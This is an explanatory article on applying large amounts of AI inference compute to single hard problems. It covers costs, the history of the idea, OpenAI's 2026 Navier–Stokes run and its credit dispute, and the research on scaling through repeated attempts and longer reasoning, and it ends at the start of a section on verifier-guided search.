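# Large amounts of computation applied to single hard problems: methods, infrastructure, costs and forecasts

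## What it means to concentrate computation on one problem

A concentrated run deliberately applies a large amount of computation to one chosen problem that has no known answer. Many copies of an AI model work on it at once for hours, days or weeks. In the best-known example, from September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model for 88 hours and published a proof on a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the run.

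Mathematicians had used computers on single problems for decades before that, but they had to write a special program for each one. The same language model can work on a proof, a piece of software or the design of an experiment. Whether the answer is worth the cost depends above all on how likely the computation is to succeed and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

### The basic terms

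A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Developers train it by running it on huge quantities of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question. The computation this takes is called inference compute, or test-time compute.

The developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later user. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that inference is a variable cost, so each use adds to the total and having more users does not dilute it. The cost of working on a single hard problem therefore includes almost nothing for training but the full price of the inference it uses.

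Training and inference overlap slightly, because a developer may have a model work at length on tasks and then train it further on the results. The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* therefore separates inference during training from inference at deployment. A concentrated run counts as inference at deployment, since the developer wants an answer from it rather than a better model.

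An output token is a unit of text, a word or part of one, that a model produces. Companies bill by the token, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much someone has run a model. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, cost $60 per million output tokens. At that rate, a thousand tokens, roughly 750 words of English, cost six cents.

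An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a document. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Using many agents also requires orchestration, which is the software and rules that divide the work, pass results between agents and restart agents that stall.

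Computation is most useful for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A verifier is whatever separates correct answers from wrong ones, such as a test, an experiment, an expert or a proof checker. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, explained its importance with a Sudoku puzzle in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Filling in the grid is hard but checking a filled grid is easy, so a solver with enough time could go through the possibilities and stop at the correct one. A person who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan, however, gains nothing from two years of thought, because checking a guess is no easier than producing one.

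In mathematics, the strictest verifier is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Someone first has to translate the proof into Lean, which is called formalization. A person must still check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes.

### Three uses of the same computers

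Most inference compute that companies hope to sell would automate work that people already do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that experiments that used to take him a week of coding now take an AI system a weekend, although he would not yet let it design a whole complex system. The system saves him time on work he could have done himself. He knows what a good result looks like, and his salary gives a fair idea of what the work is worth. A buyer has little reason to pay much more for the compute than the person would cost, unless speed itself is valuable.

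Unsolved problems have no such established rate. One way to approach them is a sweep, which uses a modest amount of computation on each of many problems and keeps whatever gets solved. The person running it does not much mind which problems those are. At an OpenAI forum in 2024, a mathematician said that his profession works on one problem for months and then moves on to the next, but that with the new tools it might "scan hundreds or thousands of problems at once".

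OpenAI's ten mathematical results from the summer of 2026 look like the product of a sweep, though the company disclosed too little to be sure. It used an internal version of its model Astra on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In a blog entry of August 1, the programmer Simon Willison reported the cost as under $2,000 per problem (Willison (2026)). However, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by TheZvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total number of tokens needed for "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which reads more naturally as the price of all ten together. A larger gap, which Willison noticed, is that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them, and the cost per solved problem would be very different if the ten successes came from a thousand attempts rather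 than ten.

In a concentrated run, an organisation chooses the problem first and lets the budget grow to fit it. The purpose of the spending is to solve that problem, though success on a related one may be some consolation. Organisations can also start with several problems and then concentrate on one. In September 2026, OpenAI tried several famous problems and then moved its agents to the one that looked most promising.

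All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so an hour of computing used on a famous conjecture is unavailable for customers' code. The two are hard to compare because automation brings a small benefit on nearly every task, while a concentrated run may produce nothing.

### How large is "very large"?

The obvious measure is cost in dollars. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, Brown (2026) put the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at less than a cent, and the typical budget of a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, at under $100. He remarked that a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than a billion times the cost of the query. The Navier–Stokes run is near the upper end of this range, since OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated its cost at "several million dollars", according to Quanta Magazine.

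Dollar figures go out of date quickly, however. Brown suggests on another slide that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That is conjecture, and a 10,000-fold drop in one year would be extraordinary, but even a much slower decline would soon make this year's record spending look unremarkable.

Token counts are a more stable measure than dollar costs because they don't change when prices fall. The Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion output tokens, which is about a million full-length books at three-quarters of a word per token. However, a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one, so counts from different models are not strictly comparable. List prices can be used to convert roughly between tokens and dollars. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, or $50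 per million tokens. At that rate, $1 million buys about 20 billion tokens.

The remaining measure is the share of a company's computers that one problem occupies. It comes closest to measuring what the company gives up, but companies rarely publish it. OpenAI's spending plans give a rough idea of the money involved. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI (2025) set out commitments to build a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres (the industry measures them by the electrical power they draw) for about $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, hoped eventually to reduce the cost to around $20 billion per gigawatt over a five-year life. At that price, one gigawatt of machines would cost about $460,000 an hour, or about $40 million for 88 hours. If the existing commitments also buy five years of use, the same 88 hours would cost more than $90 million.

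Several million dollars is a lot to spend on one theorem, but by this reckoning it is far less than a whole gigawatt site would cost for the same period. The comparison is loose, because Bubeck's estimate may not cover the same costs as Altman's, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include the number of chips. Still, it suggests that the September 2026 run was some way below the most computation that could be applied to one problem.

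### What "beyond human teams' reach" can mean

People who defend very large runs often say that they could deliver results no human team could reach. This can mean several things, the weakest being that nobody has solved the problem yet. Many problems are open because few people have tried them. In OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), Kevin Weil, who led the company's science programme, said that its model GPT-5 could prove things humans "have not done", but perhaps not yet things they "could not do". The stronger claim is very hard to establish for any particular theorem, because nobody can observe what mathematicians would have found with another decade and a few million dollars.

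People fully understand some other tasks but could never carry them out, because the tasks have too many steps for a human lifetime. The claim about human limits is easy to defend for these tasks, and the standard examples are the computer-assisted proofs of the twentieth century and later.

Computation can also be applied to work that people can do, but only slowly. Weil described a visit to Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who asked o1-preview a series of increasingly specialised questions about shock waves in a copper rod. Spears could have answered them all himself, but it would have taken him days. In the same conversation, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, described a case that is harder to classify. He asked a model for the symmetries of an equation about black holes, a calculation at the edge of his own abilities. Its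 first answer, that there were none, was wrong. After he took it through an easier version of the problem, it produced the correct answer in 18 minutes. Lupsasca had already found those symmetries, so the gain was in speed, but he thought very few people could have done the calculation his way.

Greater speed can lead researchers to answers they would not otherwise have found. A researcher who can explore ten approaches in an hour, where two used to take a week, will try ideas that previously weren't worth the time. How many of the resulting answers were "beyond reach" before depends partly on how one defines the phrase.

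### Where the idea came from

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour, a result known as the four-colour theorem. They showed by argument that it was enough to check fewer than 2,000 arrangements of regions, and then had a computer check every one, which took over a thousand hours of machine time. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof because no person could read through it.

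The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There were too many colourings (2⁷⁸²⁵) to check one at a time, so they split the problem into about a million pieces and used a program that rules out large groups of colourings at once. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores of a supercomputer in Texas and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

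These runs fully count as concentrated computation, but they worked only because people had first reduced the problem to a finite check. All of the ideas came from people. For most famous conjectures, nobody knows of such a reduction.

The more recent line of thought came out of games. As a doctoral student, Brown built poker programs, and in 2015 one of them lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. It had played immediately, without further computation during the hand. He then found that 20 seconds of computation in a hand improved play as much as using a model 100,000 times larger with 100,000 times the training. VentureBeat reports that the effect was so large he took it for a bug. His next program beat leading professionals in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, also depended on computation during play. Brown told Sequoia Capital that it took about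 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the best humans without that time. But its search method suited Go and failed in poker, so each game needed its own method. OpenAI's o1 series, from September 2024, brought longer computation to language models in a general form. Brown's slides show that running times have since grown from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, hours for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current systems.

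On October 22, 2024, a month after the release of o1, Brown spoke at the TED AI conference in San Francisco. In reply to the complaint that nobody would wait minutes, or pay dollars, for an answer from a machine, he asked the audience to raise their hands if they would pay more than $1 for a new cancer treatment, then $1,000, then $1 million. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, seems to have come up in the same talk, but the evidence is second-hand, from TwinMind's machine-generated summary of *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*. In his 2026 slides, Brown asks directly about the inference cost of a proof of the hypothesis, alongside that of new life-saving drugs.

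Pachocki extended the argument to whole data centres in OpenAI's livestream, which Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, dates to October 28. He contrasted the time models then spent on a question with the time one would want to spend on problems that really matter, "such as scientific breakthroughs". For those, he said, "you should be okay using entire data centers". He spoke of problems in the plural and named none, so he was not describing a plan to devote a data centre to a single problem. The same broadcast included the $1.4 trillion of commitments, and a company with that much hardware on order has an obvious interest in finding large uses for it.

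That interest does not make the argument wrong. Few people would dispute that a cure or a major theorem could be worth more than a few million dollars. The more doubtful assumption is that spending that much on computation would produce one. Someone may be willing to pay $10 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but $10 million of inference may produce only a long record of failed attempts.

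## The Navier–Stokes run of September 2026

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations is the clearest known example of a concentrated run, although most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from the company's own account. Mathematicians were already close to an answer when the run began, which the headline figures don't reflect.

### The problem and the version OpenAI settled

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For a three-dimensional fluid that nothing can squeeze into a smaller volume, they read:

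∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, or "blows up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity counteracts this by evening out the motion. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but for some 90 years nobody could show whether they stay smooth. Quanta Magazine points out that the answer has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

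Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, and proving any one of its four statements is enough for the prize. According to statements A and B, smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth for ever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats in every direction (B). According to C and D, flows can break down in those same two settings, respectively, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin, spinning faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

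Allowing an outside force f makes the problem easier, but not trivial. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and then calculate the force it would need, since f is whatever the other terms in the equation leave over. Usually that force becomes infinite too, so the blow-up is imposed from outside. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. This satisfies the official problem statement, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that it left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

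### From a rumour to a proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28 and considered it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On Tuesday, September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour and the new model's test results persuaded OpenAI to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones. OpenAI later realised that the rumour, which was exaggerated, concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a related problem.

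The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents in the same group could message one another. Some groups received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received C and D, so nobody had to guess in advance which way the answer would go. According to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*, David Silvester of the University of Manchester told New Scientist that it had been unclear from the start whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

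OpenAI also set the agents problems it thought would be easier. One was the same blow-up question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and, to OpenAI's surprise, found a solution that blows up without any outside force.

The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and feed them back in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. During the run, a further-trained version of the internal model became available, and OpenAI switched the agents to it.

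The agents produced the proof on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. Those 88 hours include the work on Euler. If the Euler group was among the first to start, about 38 hours remained for the enlarged effort on Navier–Stokes, though some groups had been working on that problem from the beginning. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it, finishing on September 6. OpenAI published the checked proof on September 8.

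### Tokens, messages and money

OpenAI published token and message counts both for Navier–Stokes and for all the problems it tried. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these counts and GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million output tokens.

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
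| Output tokens per message | about 48,000 | about 61,000 |
| Cost at the public rate | $6.5 million | $15 million |

Dividing 130 billion tokens among 10,000 agents gives 13 million tokens each, or roughly a hundred books. Over 88 hours, the total averages about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 a second for each agent. These averages assume that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours and that they alone produced the tokens. Neither is likely, because 10,000 is OpenAI's approximate figure for the agents running at once in the successful group, other groups also worked on Navier–Stokes, and many agents joined only after the Euler result. If nearly all the tokens came in the last 38 hours, the rate was closer to 950,000 a second. The counts also exclude the text the agents read, which takes computation to process.

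The Euler result took 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents for 38 hours, or 380,000 agent-hours, about 75 times as many. OpenAI gave no token count for Euler. If each agent wrote 41 tokens a second, as in the Navier–Stokes run, the Euler result would have taken about 740 million tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at the public rate. This estimate is rough because the Euler agents may have written at a different speed.

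OpenAI executives told reporters on a call that solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The $6.5 million in the table is consistent with that, but it is based on public prices rather than OpenAI's own costs, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. A figure of $22 million also circulates, but its origin is unknown and it is unconfirmed. Other unsourced estimates include at least $10 million, from Port's Estonian radio commentary *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, and more than $40 million, from 0dev's *OpenAI Reports Navier-Stokes Singularity Discovery Using 10,000 AI Agents*.

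More than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Leaving all of them out of the price would be misleading, because OpenAI started on several problems at once and only later settled on Navier–Stokes. Anyone repeating the exercise on another famous problem would also have to pay for work on the problems they dropped.

### How near people already were

"Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo presented a blow-up of the Euler equations inside a cylinder. They simulated a promising flow on a computer and then accounted for every possible numerical error, which became the usual approach. In his 2021 dissertation, Córdoba's doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead developed a way to construct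 blow-ups by analysis alone. By 2023 he and Córdoba had constructed one for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force.

Terence Tao (2026) outlines the idea in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equations can be written as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the force. The construction starts from a smooth flow, u₁, and adds a finer, rapidly varying correction, u₂, that keeps N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) close to zero. This makes the flow wilder but hardly changes the force. Repeating this with ever finer corrections should, in the limit, produce a flow that blows up under a force that stays smooth. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the existing flow amplifies each new correction exponentially, so the correction becomes dominant just before the blow-up but barely affects the larger flow in return. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could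 give each layer a smooth force, but they were still missing a smooth force for the infinite sum of layers, which the Millennium problem required.

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for most of a year with several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before a breakthrough on August 15, 2026. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published the proof late on September 7, along with results on two simpler fluid equations, and said they also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

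Tao wrote about their work a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. He thought the method was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes and that someone could feasibly do this in the near future. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought that repeating the existing techniques would not be enough, because viscosity smooths the flow, RMF24 reports. But Martin Hairer of the Swiss university EPFL said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that, among the great problems, "everyone agreed that this [Navier–Stokes] would be the next one that got solved."

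### The dispute over credit

In a statement published alongside his results, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress in the previous week and had adopted their method to solve the full problem, Scientific American reports. The pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and he had asked OpenAI whether the new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data but did not answer his question about training. Buckmaster did not claim to know that OpenAI had used their work.

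The two sides had spoken on September 6. OpenAI says it still believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a simultaneous release that would recognise their priority. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered either to wait for him to publish or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster turned the offers down. He and Alpöge then released their papers before they had finished making them readable, and Buckmaster publicly apologised for the quality of the writing.

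OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. In its announcement, it conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, which it considered unlikely but could not rule out. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI later investigated internally and ruled out any effect of Buckmaster's Codex prompts on the system, through training or otherwise. This is a much stronger assurance, but it relies on OpenAI's investigation of itself.

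The mathematics is only weak evidence of a leak. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from theirs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the underlying strategy, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also given the versions with a force to separate groups of agents, so it needed no inside knowledge to have agents working on them.

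Even on OpenAI's account, the pair's work helped to start the run. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is useful because it suggests that the problem can now be solved and is worth an expensive attempt, and OpenAI could benefit from that without seeing any of the proof.

### How much came from computation

OpenAI's account does not attribute any mathematical step in the proof to its researchers, but they made many of the decisions that led to it. They chose the problems, including Euler, saw what its solution might mean for Navier–Stokes, and moved the agents to that problem. They also told the groups of agents to try different approaches and had their insights combined. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

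It is harder to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI has published no comparable run with, say, 1,000 agents or an older model. The Euler result suggests that the quality of the model mattered a great deal, since a hundred agents were enough to solve a well-known open problem. The question is harder still because the model changed during the run, and the improved version may have found a proof that its predecessor would have missed with any number of agents. If Bubeck is right about the methods, the Euler proof may have helped mostly by showing OpenAI where to direct its agents, rather than by supplying the technique.

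Later work suggests that the September run brought the answer forward by months rather than decades. On November 20, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result, which follows because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. The pair used a different method. According to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they built an approximate solution numerically and then used rigorous error estimates to show that an exact one lies nearby. Their timing doesn't show how long unaided mathematicians would have taken, because they made heavy use of AI. They also knew by then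 that a blow-up with a force was possible.

Outsiders cannot yet fully check the November result. The authors supplied a Lean formalization but held back a numerical file on which the proof depends, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports.

### Where the proof stands

As of early December 2026, mathematicians generally believe that OpenAI's theorem is true, but they have learned little from its proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page manuscript. He was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed an open letter criticising the AI companies' approach. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Tao considers solving such problems only a proxy for understanding them.

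A further weakness of the written proof is that it differs from the Lean code, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, because it uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the argument for it differ. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but does not verify the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

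The Euler result is better established. On November 20, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a human-readable proof of the version without a force, with a Lean formalization, and Tao ranks it as the best digested of that day's announcements. Human checking of the Navier–Stokes solution is not yet complete. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reported on December 2 that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had announced in November.

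The Clay Mathematics Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Even if such an outlet published the proof this month, the institute could not consider it for the prize before December 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

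## How more computation produces a solution

There are five main ways to use extra inference compute on one problem. A model can reason for longer or make many separate attempts. Software can use a verifier to steer the search, or have the model improve a population of programs over many rounds. Several agents can also work in parallel and share what they find. OpenAI's September run combined several of these methods, but researchers mostly study them one at a time, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

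### Longer reasoning

The simplest method, which researchers call sequential scaling, is to let one model write out more reasoning before it gives a single answer. The model can go back when a step fails, and each step can build on everything before it.

Developers mostly train models to reason at length, but they can also force them to. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a technique called budget forcing, in which software blocks the marker that ends a model's reasoning. The software can also add the word "Wait", which makes the model more likely to reconsider, or insert the marker itself to cut the reasoning short.

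At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI combined long reasoning with parallel agents. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said the team "threw a lot of compute at problem six", but the model returned "No answer". This was still better than a false proof. Noam Brown also pointed out that testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month.

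More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared ways of using 16,000 tokens on school and competition mathematics. Several parallel chains gave about 22% more accuracy than one chain that the software kept extending by adding "Wait". The comparison is a little unfair to long reasoning, because forcing a model to continue after it has finished is cruder than training it to use the time well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on knowledge. If a model never learned a fact, such as the capital of Bhutan, it can't work it out by reasoning.

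### Repeated attempts

A developer can instead give the model the same problem many times and keep any correct answer. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Let p be the success probability per attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is everything else:

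coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pk), so coverage depends almost entirely on pk, the expected number of correct attempts.

| Success probability per attempt | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 63% |

The chance of solving the problem depends on the success probability per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, so making a model 100 times as likely to succeed on each attempt helps as much as making 100 times as many attempts. Suppose each attempt uses 2 million output tokens, which would cost $100 at GPT-6 Astra's public rate. With a model that has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, a 63% chance of at least one success would cost $100 million. With a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it would cost $1 million, provided that each attempt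 costs no more.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early measurements of coverage. Models made as many as 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and as many as 250 at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, covered 82.9% of a sample from the MATH set with 100 attempts per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. An even smaller model's coverage of programming contest problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

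Repetition could even save money. The DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults in five attempts for $10.80, while GPT-4o fixed 24% in one attempt for $39. But repetition didn't help every model. The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspected that they had been trained on too little code.

These models are now very old, and all the problems had known answers. Still, the experiments showed how much repeated attempts can improve a weak model's results, and that repetition helps only if each attempt has some chance of success.

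### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

The formula assumes a known p, and nobody knows p for an open problem. Suppose there is an even chance that a model's p is 2 in 10,000 and an even chance that it is zero because the model lacks some essential idea. The average p is 1 in 10,000, as in the table, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is only 43%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. The attempts are correlated, in that each failure makes it more likely that the others will fail too.

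Differences in difficulty between problems can greatly reduce the number solved by repeated attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on MATH problems, so if every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. Using measured success rates, Iyengar (2026) calculated in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model has limited benefit if it fails on the same problems, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to do; their success rates across problems had a correlation of 0.80.

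Differences in difficulty also explain a puzzle in the 2024 results. According to the formula, the chance of failure on any one problem falls exponentially as attempts increase. Across a whole set of problems, however, the average improved much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at 128 MATH problems separately and confirmed that failure on each one did fall exponentially. The easy problems soon drop out, and the average is then dominated by problems with a tiny p. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the number of problems with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. If b were 0.3, for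 example, ten times as many attempts would only halve the share of problems left unsolved.

The smooth curves in these studies therefore describe a sweep over many problems much better than a concentrated run on one. The problems in a sweep vary in difficulty, so a larger budget reliably solves a few more of them. A single problem has one value of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and it is hard to estimate from early failures. Ten thousand failed attempts would be unsurprising if p were 1 in 100,000, in which case another few hundred thousand would probably produce a solution. The same failures would also be unsurprising if p were zero and no number of attempts could succeed.

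### One long attempt or many short ones

Many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt when the steps of a calculation must be done in order. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple case. A model receives a jumbled list of connections that form two separate paths, and has to say which of two end points lies on the same path as the starting point. Following the path by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time always gives the right answer, and takes at most L − 1 look-ups for a path of length L. With (L − 2)/2 look-ups or fewer, the answer is no more accurate than a coin toss, and neither is a majority vote among a million such answers.

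In a harder version, the path has a series of junctions, each with a short and a long way round. Attempts that are somewhat too short can succeed by luck, but the number needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The proof relies on a simplified picture of how a model reasons, but Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with small models they had trained and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Over part of the range, making up for a slightly shorter chain took far more parallel attempts.

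This is consistent with the finding that parallel chains can beat one overlong chain. A problem seems to need some minimum length of reasoning, below which extra attempts are nearly useless. Once each attempt is long enough, further length may add little, and the money is better spent on more attempts. Nobody knows the minimum for an open conjecture. Long chains also take more computation per token, because in the usual model design the total computation grows with the square of the text length.

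Adding agents does not lengthen the chain of reasoning that any one agent can produce in a given time. At the average rate estimated for the September run, one agent would write about 13 million tokens in 88 hours, whether it ran alongside 10 other agents or 10,000. If the only route to a proof had required 100 million tokens of consecutive reasoning, the run would have failed no matter how much was spent on more agents.

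Long chains have a further weakness, which is that errors build up. If each step is correct with probability p (here the chance for one step rather than a whole attempt) and the model never corrects itself, t steps all succeed with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with probability s:

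H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 690. An improvement that barely changes scores on short tests can therefore make long tasks possible, which is another reason to expect a lot from better models.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out a plan they already have. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, and asked it to keep a running total as they named words one by one. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy fell partly because the record each model worked from included its own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted more errors in that record, the models made more errors afterwards.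 Models trained to reason at length did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Real research is harder than addition, but the simple formula leaves out a reasoning model's ability to catch some of its mistakes.

### Search guided by a verifier

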